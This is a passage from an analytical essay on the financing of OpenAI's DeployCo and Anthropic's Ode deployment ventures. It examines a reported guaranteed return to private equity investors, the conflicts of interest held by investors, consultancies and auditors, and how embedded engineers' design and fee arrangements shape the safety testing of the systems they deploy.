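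Of these three reports, only the Financial Times report describes the return as annual. Read literally, the Axios wording could mean a total gain of 17.5% over the five years, or about 3.3% a year. That is hard to believe, because no private equity firm would regard 3.3% as a sweetener, and Reuters' comparison with preferred instruments makes sense only for a yearly rate. The Financial Times also noted that 17.5% is roughly the lowest return a private equity fund might aim for.

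Nobody has reported whether the return compounds, meaning that each year's unpaid gain also earns 17.5% in later years. The Financial Times mentions only private equity backers, so it is unclear whether DeployCo's other investors, which include a bank, SoftBank Corp. and three consultancies, were promised the same return.

It is also unclear how OpenAI would cover a shortfall. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* describes the arrangement as preferred equity on which OpenAI absorbs any shortfall, but cites no source. OpenAI might not have to pay in cash. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's initial $500 million contribution to DeployCo consists of its own equity, which the venture could use to buy technology from other firms. If so, OpenAI may have kept the right to pay investors in stock as well.

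### The cost on $4 billion

The sums below assume that the promise covers the full $4 billion of outside money.

| Reading of the 17.5% | Gain over five years | Gain plus original capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, compounded, all due at the end | $4.96 billion | $8.96 billion |
| Yearly, without compounding | $3.50 billion | $7.50 billion |
| A single gain for the whole period | $0.70 billion | $4.70 billion |

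Without compounding, the guaranteed return would cost $700 million a year. The revenue DeployCo would need to cover this depends on its profit margin and on whether the outside investors are paid first. If they are, they receive the first $700 million of profit. If profits are instead divided by shareholding, and the outside investors hold about 29%, DeployCo has to make $2.45 billion in profit before their share reaches $700 million.

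| Assumed profit margin | Yearly revenue needed if investors come first | Yearly revenue needed if profits follow shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| 20% | $3.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 30% | $2.3 billion | $8.2 billion |

Even the smallest of these figures is a lot for a company with hundreds of engineers. If it had 500 engineers and a 20% margin, each engineer would have to bring in $7 million a year for profits to cover the investors' return, which is paid first. Consultancies usually earn well under $1 million per employee. According to 赵, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers in July.

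The investors are therefore probably counting on their shares to rise in value before they sell them or hand them back in 2031. For a 29% holding to be worth $8.96 billion, DeployCo would have to be worth about $31 billion, compared with $14 billion at its launch. If it reached that value and the investors could sell at that price, OpenAI would owe them nothing extra.

Some firms doubted that such a venture would be profitable enough. Reuters reported that at least two private equity firms turned down both OpenAI and Anthropic. One was Thoma Bravo, a large buyer of software companies, whose managing partner questioned the ventures' long-term profits.

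Accounts differ on why OpenAI would promise so much. om.co's *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (2026) suggests, in what it calls a "harsh read", that OpenAI needs money and private equity is the last big source available to it. The Next Web says OpenAI, which had already raised $110 billion in February, wants access to the investors' portfolio companies. The Next Web's account fits the figures better, since $4 billion would have lasted about five weeks at the rate OpenAI was losing money in the third quarter of 2026. But om.co also argues that the venture shifts the cost of engineers away from OpenAI. Reuters' sources said much the same, adding that this would help both developers before they sold shares to the public.

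### Does the promise shorten the checks?

The worry about deployment oversight can be set out as an argument:

1. If DeployCo falls short, OpenAI has to find the money.
2. Faster deployment brings DeployCo more income, or brings it sooner.
3. Careful checks delay deployment.
4. So OpenAI has a reason to shorten the checks.

OpenAI controls DeployCo, so it could act on such a reason. How strong the reason is depends on the first three steps.

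OpenAI could pay $700 million a year from its other revenue, since that is just 1.4% of the annualized figure in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). However, it has no profits to pay it from. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Any cash for DeployCo's backers would in effect come from OpenAI's other investors. OpenAI can afford this while it can still raise money, so a bad year at DeployCo would not force it to cut corners. But it would add an unwelcome expense when sales, according to EconoTimes, were already nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

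Finishing a project sooner brings income forward, but a system that fails can leave the venture without its fee or the customer, and with repairs to pay for. Suppose a project will earn DeployCo $10 million in profit, and three more months of testing would delay that profit but leave the engineers free for other work. At 17.5% a year, the delay costs about $400,000. The testing is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing the whole $10 million by more than four percentage points, a modest requirement for a new system in a hospital or a bank.

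The calculation changes if the engineers have to stay during the testing. A team that spends twelve months on each project instead of nine completes a quarter fewer projects. To make up for this, the testing would have to raise the success rate by a third, say from 66% to 88%. A shortage of engineers may therefore create much more pressure than the guarantee does, and any busy consultancy has that problem.

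Some checks help make a system useful rather than delay it. 赵 describes a credit risk tool that the Spanish bank BBVA, one of DeployCo's founding partners, had been developing for months. An OpenAI engineer had the bank add AI agents that review the work of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. A bank notices when a credit tool is inaccurate and has good reason to pay for a better one. But it may not notice, or may not mind, if the tool is accurate overall but wrongly turns down a particular group of borrowers. Tests for harm to people outside the contract take time and bring in little income, so they are the most likely to be cut.

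The guarantee may also reduce pressure from the outside investors. Private equity firms normally want their companies to grow quickly because they have to sell them within a few years. If OpenAI will pay the minimum return anyway, a slow first year at DeployCo costs the investors less. The person who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI was getting "patient capital, locked up for five years". But investors who expect the minimum return whatever happens also have less reason to ask how DeployCo tests its systems.

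### Who gains from taking risks

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why people with fixed and residual claims want different amounts of risk. If a company has borrowed money, its owner keeps everything above the debt. If a gamble fails badly enough, the owner's shares become worthless and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. The owner may therefore prefer a gamble to a safe project with the same average result, while the lenders prefer the safe project. Lenders expect this, so they charge more, impose conditions or watch the company closely.

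This reasoning applies only partly to DeployCo, because its investors may have a claim on OpenAI as well as on the venture. Suppose, with invented figures, that DeployCo will be worth $12 billion in 2031 if it tests its systems carefully. If it rushes, it is equally likely to be worth $20 billion or $4 billion, which also averages $12 billion. The investors are due $9 billion and, for simplicity, nothing more.

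| Who receives what, in $ billion | Careful | Rushed, goes well | Rushed, goes badly | Rushed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, paid only from DeployCo | 9 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI, in that case | 3 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Investors, with OpenAI covering any shortfall | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenAI, in that case | 3 | 11 | −5 | 3 |

If the investors can collect only from DeployCo, rushing raises OpenAI's average gain from $3 billion to $5.5 billion, and the extra $2.5 billion comes entirely at the investors' expense. If OpenAI has to cover the shortfall, it gains nothing on average from rushing, and loses if rushing makes DeployCo less valuable overall. A true guarantee by OpenAI therefore gives it less reason to rush than a right to be paid first, although the guarantee sounds more alarming. If the promise turned out to be only a right to be paid first, the investors would need to monitor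 DeployCo closely or insist on a veto.

A true guarantee gives OpenAI more to gain or lose from DeployCo's performance. Without one, OpenAI would gain or lose about 71 cents for each dollar change in DeployCo's value, because it owns about 71% of the shares. With a guarantee, if DeployCo is below the promised level, each extra dollar of value also reduces what OpenAI owes the investors by about 29 cents, so OpenAI gains the full dollar. It also loses the full dollar when a failed project lowers the value. The guarantee therefore strengthens OpenAI's interest in both making quick sales and avoiding failures.

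The deadline could tip the balance towards speed. If the five years run from the closing of the deal, they end in 2031. A system that DeployCo sells in 2030 would add to its apparent value by then, but a fault in the system might not be discovered until 2032. The pressure to skip checks should therefore be greater near the end of the period than it is now, particularly if DeployCo is somewhat short of the target. The table leaves out harm to patients or borrowers, which affects OpenAI's calculation only if customers, courts or regulators make DeployCo or OpenAI pay for it.

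The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) argues that investors would take more of the gains from a spectacular result than they would under a traditional structure. If Axios is right about the cap on their returns, they would take less, because OpenAI keeps everything above it.

### Ode, and how to detect an effect

Nobody has reported a guaranteed return at Ode, and Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's offer to private equity firms didn't include one. Axios reported that Ode was in effect valued at the $1.5 billion its investors put in, and that Anthropic was a minority shareholder on a par with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. This suggests that Anthropic holds about 20% of Ode and is unlikely to have received many extra shares for its name and engineers.

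On those terms, Anthropic gains or loses about 20 cents through its shares when Ode's value changes by a dollar, and it owes its partners nothing if Ode underperforms. Its shares give it less reason than OpenAI has to hurry, but also less reason to prevent a costly failure. Ode's outside investors have more at stake than DeployCo's. For them to earn 17.5% a year for five years, Ode would have to be worth about $3.4 billion at the end, and they bear any shortfall themselves. Pressure to move quickly is therefore more likely to come from the investors at Ode and from OpenAI at DeployCo.

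OpenAI would be under pressure to sell even without the guarantee. In early December, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue", which values a dollar expected soon more than a dollar expected later (Constantin, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, 2026). He also wrote that most projects should have a shorter horizon, such as six months (凤凰网, *OpenAI筹备IPO*, 2026). Three months of testing would take up half of a six-month project. In the same memo, he told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, 2026, quoting Bloomberg).

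If DeployCo did begin to rush its work, the guarantee would be only one possible cause. OpenAI's own forward deployed engineers would be a better comparison than Ode, which differs from DeployCo in size, control and customers. These engineers install the same models for the same parent company, but no outside investor has a guaranteed return on their work. If DeployCo's testing periods became shorter than theirs on similar projects, especially as 2031 approached with its value below the target, that would be good evidence that the guarantee was having an effect. So would a bonus scheme that paid DeployCo's managers for reaching the 17.5%, or internal messages in which staff cited the guarantee as a reason to launch. If testing took as long in bad years as in good ones, the worry would look misplaced.

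None of this information is public, but the terms of the promise may soon be disclosed. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027, and US rules generally require a company to report shares it may have to buy back separately from its ordinary equity. If DeployCo's investors can make OpenAI buy them out, and the sum is large enough to matter to its accounts, OpenAI's filing should show how much it expects to owe them and when.

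## Investors and advisers with a stake in the customer's choice

Pressure on DeployCo or Ode to sell quickly does less damage if customers can judge the offer for themselves and turn it down. But many likely customers belong to the ventures' own investors, and others take advice on AI from consultancies that hold shares in DeployCo.

### What a conflict of interest is

A 2009 US Institute of Medicine report on doctors' ties to industry defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, might unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's health. The definition also works outside medicine. A conflict exists only if someone is relying on the professional's judgement. A mechanic hired by a buyer to inspect a car has a conflict if the dealer also pays him a commission. The dealer has no conflict in this sense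 when he praises his own cars, because the buyer knows he is there to sell them.

Bias is an actual distortion of judgement, and it can arise without a financial interest. A consultant who has spent two years installing OpenAI's products may overrate them because she knows them best. Wrongdoing requires the breach of a duty, such as hiding a commission or recommending a system that the adviser believes is worse. An adviser with a conflict of interest may be neither biased nor dishonest. McKinsey's stake in DeployCo gives it a conflict when a client asks which AI supplier to hire, but to show bias, someone would have to compare its recommendations with those of advisers who hold no stake.

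### When the investor owns the customer

OpenAI says DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Anthropic expected Ode to benefit from its backers' network of "hundreds of companies". *Kirkland Advises Blackstone on Launch of Enterprise AI Services Firm with Anthropic* (2026), a notice from Blackstone's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, includes the investors' portfolio companies in Ode's initial customer base. Some of those companies were using Ode by July. Rodney Zemmel, who heads the Blackstone team that works with its portfolio companies, wrote that Ode was "already creating poetry in our portfolio", according to The State of AI. The consultancy that Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan would have the same overlap between its customers and its investor's portfolio companies.

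A fund that owns most of a company usually appoints most of its directors, who can replace the chief executive. The fund also decides when to sell the company, and the managers often hold shares that pay out when it is sold. The fund's staff can therefore put pressure on a chief executive just by recommending Ode, because she knows that the same people will review her performance. She can refuse more easily if the fund has only a minority stake, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 2,000 businesses this applies to.

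Owners are already pressing their companies to use AI. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that finance chiefs at companies owned by private equity face growing pressure to use it in planning, forecasting and reporting. It also reports that 85% of buyers now consider a company's AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value it, so a company without them may fetch a lower price. However, a finance chief can meet this demand with any competent supplier, and there is no public report of an investor forcing a portfolio company to hire DeployCo or Ode.

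The owner also has a good reason not to steer its company towards a bad or overpriced system, because the owner would lose money on the purchase. Suppose a private equity firm owns all of a manufacturer and 20% of a deployment venture. The manufacturer pays the venture $1 million more than an equally good competitor would have charged, and all of the extra is profit for the venture.

| Case | Owner's loss on the manufacturer | Owner's gain on the venture | Net result |
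|---|---|---|---|
| Single overpayment, counting cash only | $1 million | $0.2 million | Loses $0.8 million |
| Overpayment every year; the manufacturer sells for 12 times its profit and the venture for 10 times its revenue | $12 million | $2 million | Loses $10 million |
| Single overpayment that the manufacturer's buyer ignores; the venture sells for 10 times its revenue | $1 million | $2 million | Gains $1 million |

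Overpaying every year is very expensive for the owner, because it lowers the manufacturer's profit, and a buyer will base its price on that profit. One-off projects are more worrying, because sellers of companies often persuade buyers to leave such costs out of the calculation, while investors in a fast-growing venture may assume that its revenue will continue. The owner can then make a net gain even though the manufacturer paid too much.

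These sums apply only if the same people own both holdings. A private equity firm normally runs several funds with different investors, so a pension scheme that bears part of the manufacturer's loss may have no share in the venture's gain. US law requires fund managers to disclose such conflicts to their investors. Many funds also have a committee of investors that can approve or reject a transaction, but the manufacturer's own managers have no comparable protection.

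Self-interest also does not lead the owner to prevent harm that makes the customer more profitable. If the medical coding system overcharges insurers by 3%, the physicians' group earns more, and its owner can sell it for a higher price. The billing manager who notices the error would have to complain about a system that her employer's owner helped bring in. She might still complain, particularly if she fears an investigation by the insurers, but neither the owner nor the venture has an immediate financial reason to welcome it.

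Sales to captive customers, who cannot realistically go elsewhere, are poor evidence that a venture does good work. Ode plans to sell well beyond private equity, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter summarising a Wall Street Journal report. If it does, repeat business from a customer such as a regional bank with no link to Ode's investors would be better evidence, because the bank could have left at the end of a project.

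### When the adviser owns part of the supplier

McKinsey's *Our Code of Conduct* provides a standard for judging the firm's own investment. Its list of "institutional conflicts" includes serving a client on a project where the firm has a financial interest in a "solution", such as equity or a share of revenue. The code tells staff to consider whether a situation could compromise their independence, or appear to do so to colleagues, clients or the public, and to contact the ethics department if it could or if they aren't sure.

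A project to choose an AI supplier meets this definition if DeployCo is a candidate. It probably also does if OpenAI's models are candidates, since a customer that picks them is more likely to hire DeployCo later. McKinsey says it has a programme to identify and address conflicts early. But its public code doesn't commit the firm to telling the client about them, and its detailed policy on client conflicts is internal.

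The other two consultancies have published less that applies to their stakes. Capgemini's *Group Conflict of Interest Policy* (2021) covers employees whose personal interests might affect their judgement or their loyalty to Capgemini. An employee who recommends DeployCo because Capgemini owns part of it would be loyal to Capgemini but would be putting the firm's interests ahead of the client's. Under Bain & Company's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, suppliers are to avoid "actual and potential conflicts of interest", but the code doesn't cover the firm's advice to its own clients. Neither firm mentioned conflicts when it announced its investment in DeployCo.

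Capgemini and Bain & Company both explained what they hoped to gain. Capgemini (2026) expects closer access to OpenAI's research and product development, and a larger share of the market for AI projects. Bain & Company (2026) is offering its private equity clients and their portfolio companies priority access to joint work with DeployCo. It is also using OpenAI's technology in due diligence, a buyer's investigation of a company before acquiring it.

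A small bias in advice could matter most during due diligence. A fund considering buying a software company will want to know whether AI agents could soon replace its product. Bain & Company would answer that question while owning part of a business that builds such agents. After the purchase, the fund may ask how AI could raise the company's profits, and DeployCo is an obvious answer. If the fund belongs to Advent or TPG, the company's managers will then hear the same recommendation from their owner and their consultant, and may take it as two independent opinions even though both firms hold shares in DeployCo.

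The shares may have little influence on individual recommendations. None of the three consultancies has disclosed the size of its stake, but suppose one owns 1%, which would be worth $140 million at DeployCo's launch valuation. If its advice wins DeployCo a $10 million contract with a 20% profit margin, the consultancy's share of the profit is $20,000. It could earn far more by installing OpenAI's products itself. OpenAI's partner directory page *McKinsey & Company* describes McKinsey as identifying uses for AI, building and deploying the agents, and helping to evaluate them. A consultancy that does this work has a large interest in the client choosing a product its staff know how to install, even if it owns no shares in the supplier.

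A stake of that size could still affect decisions at the top of the firm. If DeployCo doubled in value, the 1% holding would gain $140 million, which is enough to influence which developer's products the consultancy trains thousands of people to install. A consultant would then recommend OpenAI because most of her colleagues are certified in its tools, even if she had never thought about DeployCo's share price.

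### "Claude-first" and vendor neutrality

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, reported that Ode's founders describe their approach as "Claude-first", using Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' models where they cannot. Ode does not claim to be a vendor-neutral adviser, which would compare products on the client's needs without preferring any supplier. But it can use other models in at least some cases, which limits Anthropic's power over it as a supplier.

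How much the preference costs customers depends on what "can" means. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a manufacturer needs a system that reads invoices with at least 95% accuracy. Claude reaches 98% at a cost of $200,000 a year, and a rival model reaches 97% for $80,000. A neutral adviser would ask whether the extra percentage point is worth $120,000 a year. An engineer following a strict Claude-first rule would choose Claude without asking, because it can do the job. If Claude reached only 90%, both would choose the rival. The rule therefore costs customers most on routine work that several models can do well enough.

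The preference also affects the first conversation with a customer. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a typical project as starting with a small team that works out where Claude can have the greatest impact. The team might find that a billing department needs better forms or ordinary software, but its task is to find where Claude can help most. DeployCo's projects begin by diagnosing where AI in general can create the most value, though its engineers then build on OpenAI's models.

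Ode's engineers used to have closer ties to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Fractional AI would end its 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal to join the new venture. This contradicts any claim that OpenAI ended the partnership after the purchase, perhaps to punish Fractional AI for siding with a competitor.

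Its engineers can presumably still buy access to OpenAI's models like anyone else, but they are likely to know less about those models each year, and they decide when Claude is not good enough. That could bias even an engineer who wants the best system for the customer.

Customers can at least tell from the name "Ode with Anthropic" that the company has a preference for Anthropic. A mid-sized manufacturer that hires Ode is dealing with a seller and can get a second quotation. A client that pays McKinsey or Bain & Company to choose among suppliers is paying for independent advice, so it has more reason to feel misled if it later learns that its adviser has a stake in the choice.

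### Goldman Sachs and BBVA

Goldman Sachs has invested in both DeployCo and Ode, and Anthropic listed the bank's growth equity business among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. Goldman Sachs is also the first bank named on the cover of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. The bank named first usually leads the underwriters, which buy shares from the company at a discount and resell them to investors.

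Goldman Sachs owns part of both ventures, so it has little reason to favour OpenAI's over Anthropic's. If a corporate client asks the bank to recommend an AI supplier, it may profit from recommending either one. But it would earn nothing from its stakes if the client hired a firm that installs Google's models or decided to wait a year. The bank may therefore have an incentive to encourage the client to buy from one of the two ventures now. It may also learn confidential plans from two direct competitors.

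Different parts of Goldman probably hold these roles. In the press release announcing Ode, Anthropic and its partners described Goldman's alternative investments business as part of its asset management arm. Goldman's investment bankers handle share sales. Banks normally restrict what information passes between these two divisions. The restrictions can stop a banker from learning Ode's private sales figures, but Goldman's senior executives still benefit when both divisions do well.

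As an underwriter of Anthropic's share sale, Goldman Sachs had to investigate the company's business, because US law makes underwriters liable for a misleading prospectus unless they have checked it with reasonable care. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, has a rule on underwriters' conflicts that applies mainly when a bank owns at least 10% of the company selling the shares or will receive at least 5% of the proceeds. The 10% of Ode's cash that Goldman reportedly provided would not count, because Ode is a different company. That seems reasonable, as $150 million is tiny compared with Anthropic's value, and Ode's prospects could hardly have changed the bank's view of the share sale.

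BBVA is a customer of OpenAI's engineers and an investor in DeployCo, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026) confirms. The bank has little reason to overpay, since even if it owned 1% of DeployCo, it would recover at most one cent of each extra dollar it spent there. The bigger problem is that its stake could bias its opinion of the work. According to 赵, the bank's own head of risk transformation reported that an OpenAI engineer had helped to raise the accuracy of BBVA's credit tool. He may be right, but his employer gains if other banks believe him. Similar results published by a bank that owns no shares in DeployCo would be more persuasive.

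### Accounting firms that install AI and check it

An assurance provider examines something and reports on it to people who cannot check it themselves. The audit of a company's accounts is the best-known example. Deloitte and PwC audit accounts and sell assurance on AI systems, and Anthropic names both among the firms that install Claude. *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* (Haranas, 2026) reports that PwC also belongs to OpenAI's partner network.

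The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars an accounting firm from having a "direct or material indirect business relationship" with a company it audits, though the firm may provide permitted professional services to that company and buy its products as an ordinary customer. To keep firms from auditing their own work, a separate rule bans certain services for audit clients, including the design of software that produces information significant to their accounts, unless the auditor will not have to check the results.

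The SEC has enforced the rule on business relationships in a similar case. Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft, a software company, while its own consultants earned fees by installing PeopleSoft's products. The two firms also promoted their relationship to customers. In 2004 an SEC administrative judge banned Ernst & Young from accepting new publicly traded audit clients for six months.

| What an accounting firm does | Do the SEC's independence rules allow it? |
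|---|---|
| Audits Anthropic's accounts and markets Claude jointly with Anthropic | No, because this is a direct business relationship with an audit client |
| Audits a listed hospital group and installs its medical coding system | No, because the codes determine the revenue in the accounts |
| Audits a listed hospital group and installs a tool for drafting job advertisements | Usually, if the group's audit committee approves in advance |
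| Installs a coding system at a group it doesn't audit, then assesses whether the system is safe | The rules don't apply |
| Belongs to the Claude Partner Network and assesses a system that Ode built on Claude | The rules don't apply |

The SEC wrote these rules to protect people who rely on company accounts, and the rules do not protect a patient who relies on an AI system or a hospital that wants an honest opinion of one. American professional standards require an accountant to be independent when issuing a formal assurance report, but a firm can call its work an "assessment" or a "readiness review" and sell it as consulting. A customer should find out whether it is buying an assurance report or consulting.

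A member of Anthropic's network also has its own reason to approve a system. It needs customers with Claude in production to reach the higher tiers, and a system it installed might not count if the member then failed it in an assessment. If Ode installed the system, the member gains no such credit by approving it, but may hesitate to criticise a product it sells elsewhere.

These rules may explain why none of the big accounting firms is among the three consultancies that invested in DeployCo. PwC, for example, has long audited Goldman Sachs, and owning a company together with an audit client could itself be a forbidden business relationship. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini don't audit accounts, so they had no such obstacle. They are subject mainly to their own policies rather than to the stricter independence rules that bind the accounting firms.

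### Cisco's investment in KPMG's consultants

Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, made a similar deal during an earlier technology boom. In August 1999, it agreed to invest about $1 billion in KPMG's consulting business for roughly a fifth of the shares. KPMG planned to expand its internet work, and Cisco wanted more people who could design networks around its products.

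Because KPMG was also an accounting firm, the deal had to comply with the SEC's independence requirements, which already restricted business relationships between auditors and the companies they audited. KPMG could take Cisco's money because PricewaterhouseCoopers audited Cisco, but KPMG could not have become Cisco's auditor while the two owned a company together. The requirements could also affect the consultants' other deals, because a joint venture with one of KPMG's audit clients might have compromised that client's audit as long as KPMG's audit partnership held a large stake in the consulting business. KPMG separated the consulting business in early 2000, and the new company went public in 2001 and renamed itself BearingPoint in 2002.

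The independence requirements did not protect a client that asked KPMG's consultants whose network equipment to buy. The client had to find out for itself whether the consultants favoured Cisco. Comparing their recommendations before and after Cisco's investment would provide strong evidence on whether such stakes bias advice, but nobody seems to have done so.

Cisco, the supplier, bought part of the adviser, KPMG, whereas DeployCo's advisers bought part of the supplier's subsidiary. KPMG's consultants therefore did not automatically gain when Cisco sold more equipment, though they might have favoured Cisco to please a large shareholder or to use the staff its money had paid for. DeployCo's advisers gain whenever the subsidiary becomes more valuable, so their financial conflict is more direct, although their stakes may be much smaller relative to their business.

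### Disclosure, recusal and separate assessors

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it is already partly in place because the three consultancies' investments are public. Before receiving a recommendation, a client choosing a supplier also needs to be told in writing how large the stake is, whether the people advising it will share in the gains, and what the firm will earn from installing each candidate's product.

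Even full disclosure can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the volunteers learned of this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. But in later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A disclosure rule might therefore discourage consultancies from buying such stakes, but it would do less about stakes they already hold.

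Disclosure is of little use to a portfolio company, whose managers already know who owns it. It would help more if the fund's directors recused themselves and left the choice of AI supplier to the company's managers and any independent directors. They could also require at least one competing bid. The managers would still want to please the fund, but a cheaper written bid would make it harder to push through a bad deal, especially if the fund's investors could ask to see the bid.

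A consultancy cannot easily recuse itself, because the whole firm owns the stake. It could decline to choose between AI suppliers for clients, but it would lose some of its most valuable work. It is simpler for the client to hire one firm to choose the supplier and bar that firm from installing the system. The adviser then can't earn installation fees, which probably influence it more than the shares do. This arrangement adds a second contract and some delay, so it makes more sense for a hospital's coding system than for a tool that summarises meetings.

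Once a system is running, the best protection is an assessor that owns no shares in the venture and does not belong to the developer's partner network. Such assessors are hard to find because the firms that know Claude or OpenAI's models well have usually joined the partner networks to learn about them. A firm such as PwC that works with both Anthropic and OpenAI may compare them fairly, but it still earns more when clients deploy AI than when they don't. Smaller testing firms have fewer ties to developers but less experience.

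Whoever hires the assessor can influence the result. An assessor hired by DeployCo will want DeployCo to hire it again, and one hired by a portfolio company answers indirectly to that company's owner. The company's lenders or liability insurer would often be better placed to hire the assessor, provided they have no stake in the venture. They lose money if the system causes an expensive failure and gain nothing if DeployCo or Ode wins another customer.

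## Embedded engineers and payment for results

An outside assessor usually arrives after a venture's engineers have made most of the choices that determine how safe a system is. They make these choices over months inside the customer's business, and how the customer pays them affects how much time they spend on each.

### From diagnosis to maintenance

OpenAI says DeployCo's engineers first work out where AI could help a customer most, then pick a few workflows to start with, together with the customer's managers. The engineers then build, test and release the system inside the customer's organisation. Anthropic describes similar projects and adds that Ode will support customers over the long term.

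The teams are small. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house programme, said a team usually has one to five engineers and stays for a few months to several years, 赵 reports. Ode's engineers work in teams of three at Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers that Blackstone owns, according to Parekh.

Anthropic's example of the physician practices covers only the start of a project, when engineers meet with clinicians and IT staff. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*, a job advertisement for OpenAI's own team, lists the later duties. The table applies those duties to the practices.

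| Stage | Work at the practices | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Engineers watch where clinicians' hours go | Which tasks to leave to people |
| Choice of workflows | Managers and clinicians pick a few, such as medical coding and requests for insurers' approval | Limits on use, such as no advice on treatment |
| Connection | Engineers link Claude to patient records and billing software | Permissions: which records the system can read, and whether it can change them |
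| Testing | Engineers compare its output with clinicians' answers on past cases | The test cases and the pass mark |
| Release | One clinic starts using it, then the others | Which outputs a person must approve, and where doubtful cases go |
| Maintenance | Engineers fix faults and adapt the system to new billing codes | Which changes require a repeat of the tests |

Few of these decisions look like safety decisions at the time. An engineer connecting the system to patient records may find it quicker to give it access to everything than to work out which fields it needs. But a system that only drafts letters to insurers doesn't need to change records, and withholding that ability prevents it from changing one by mistake. In another job advertisement, OpenAI asks for people who have worked on systems where permissions, audit trails and limits on data access shaped the design.

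Rare faults are hard to find by testing. Suppose the system confuses two patients with the same name once in every 2,000 records. A random sample of 500 records has only about a 22% chance of including such a case, so the engineers could test carefully and still miss the fault. They have to ask the receptionists and nurses what goes wrong in an ordinary week, and then add those cases to the test.

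Somebody also has to decide whether the system is ready. The bank BNY has an AI release board that reconsiders projects before they go into production, according to a customer story published by OpenAI. A group of physician practices is unlikely to have anything similar. Its managers will probably ask the engineers, who will then be judging their own work.

The last duty listed in the healthcare advertisement is "handoff", when the customer's staff take over. If the venture's engineers have left by the time a new model version arrives, the practices need someone with the knowledge and time to rerun the tests.

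### BBVA's credit risk tool

BBVA's tool is one of the few projects with a published figure for its effect. The bank's team had worked on it for months before an OpenAI engineer helped them redesign it and add the checking agents. These changes raised its accuracy from under 60% to 80%. The engineer appears to have come from OpenAI's in-house team, since, by 赵's account, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers when the Wall Street Journal reported the story.

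BBVA already had experience with this kind of work. OpenAI says the bank's employees had created more than 2,900 custom versions of ChatGPT within five months, including one that helps credit analysts gather information from various sources. OpenAI doesn't connect that version with the later tool, but the bank's experience makes the improvement more impressive, because the engineer was helping people who had already tried hard to solve the problem.

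The old tool was under 60% accurate, so it was wrong on more than 40 cases in every 100, while the new one is wrong on 20. If the checking agents were responsible for the whole gain, they found and corrected more than half of the errors. The engineer changed other things too, so the agents may have contributed less.

If the checkers run on the same model as the agents they review, they may share its blind spots and miss the same errors. A human analyst might then find the remaining errors harder to spot than the ones the checkers removed, because they are more plausible.

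BBVA's 80% figure could be the share of applicants whose risk the tool rated as an experienced analyst would have, or the share of facts it copied correctly from company accounts. The figure also depends on the cases used to calculate it. If the team adjusted the tool until it did well on those cases, the tool will do worse on new ones.

Different kinds of error can also produce the same score. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would fail to repay. A tool that identified all 100 but also turned down 200 reliable borrowers would be 80% accurate. A tool that approved all 100 bad loans and turned down 100 reliable borrowers would also be 80% accurate. A tool that approved everybody would be useless but would score 90%.

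How the bank handles the remaining fifth matters as much as the score. If an analyst checks every result against the original documents, most errors only delay the work. If analysts look only at cases the checking agents flag, nobody examines the errors the agents missed. The reported figures are good evidence that the engineer improved the tool, but they don't show whether BBVA could safely let it make decisions without an analyst.

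### Three ways to charge

Consultancies have traditionally charged for time. An engineer paid by the day loses nothing by spending a week on unusual test cases, so this method does little to discourage careful work, although a customer worried about the bill may cut the testing short. Charging for time also gives the consultancy little reason to finish, and the customer pays in full even if the system never works.

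AI developers usually charge for model usage, counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in July that American companies "are paying for tokens that create no value", Tom's Hardware reported. Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, made the same complaint to investors in August, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Palantir sells software that competes with the developers' own services, so both men have an interest in making this complaint. But customers do pay for tokens whether or not the output is useful.

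Charging for usage can favour some safety measures. Agents that check other agents, like those at BBVA, use more tokens, so a developer earns more when engineers add them. The developer earns nothing extra when a nurse reviews the output, and it loses income if the engineers find that a simple rule in the billing software would be enough.

With payment for results, the fee depends on a measured gain for the customer, such as hours saved or extra revenue. The Information reported that Ode was pushing to be paid this way. Private equity firms and AI developers were still working out how to charge the ventures' customers and how to hire enough engineers. Ode has not published a formula for its fees.

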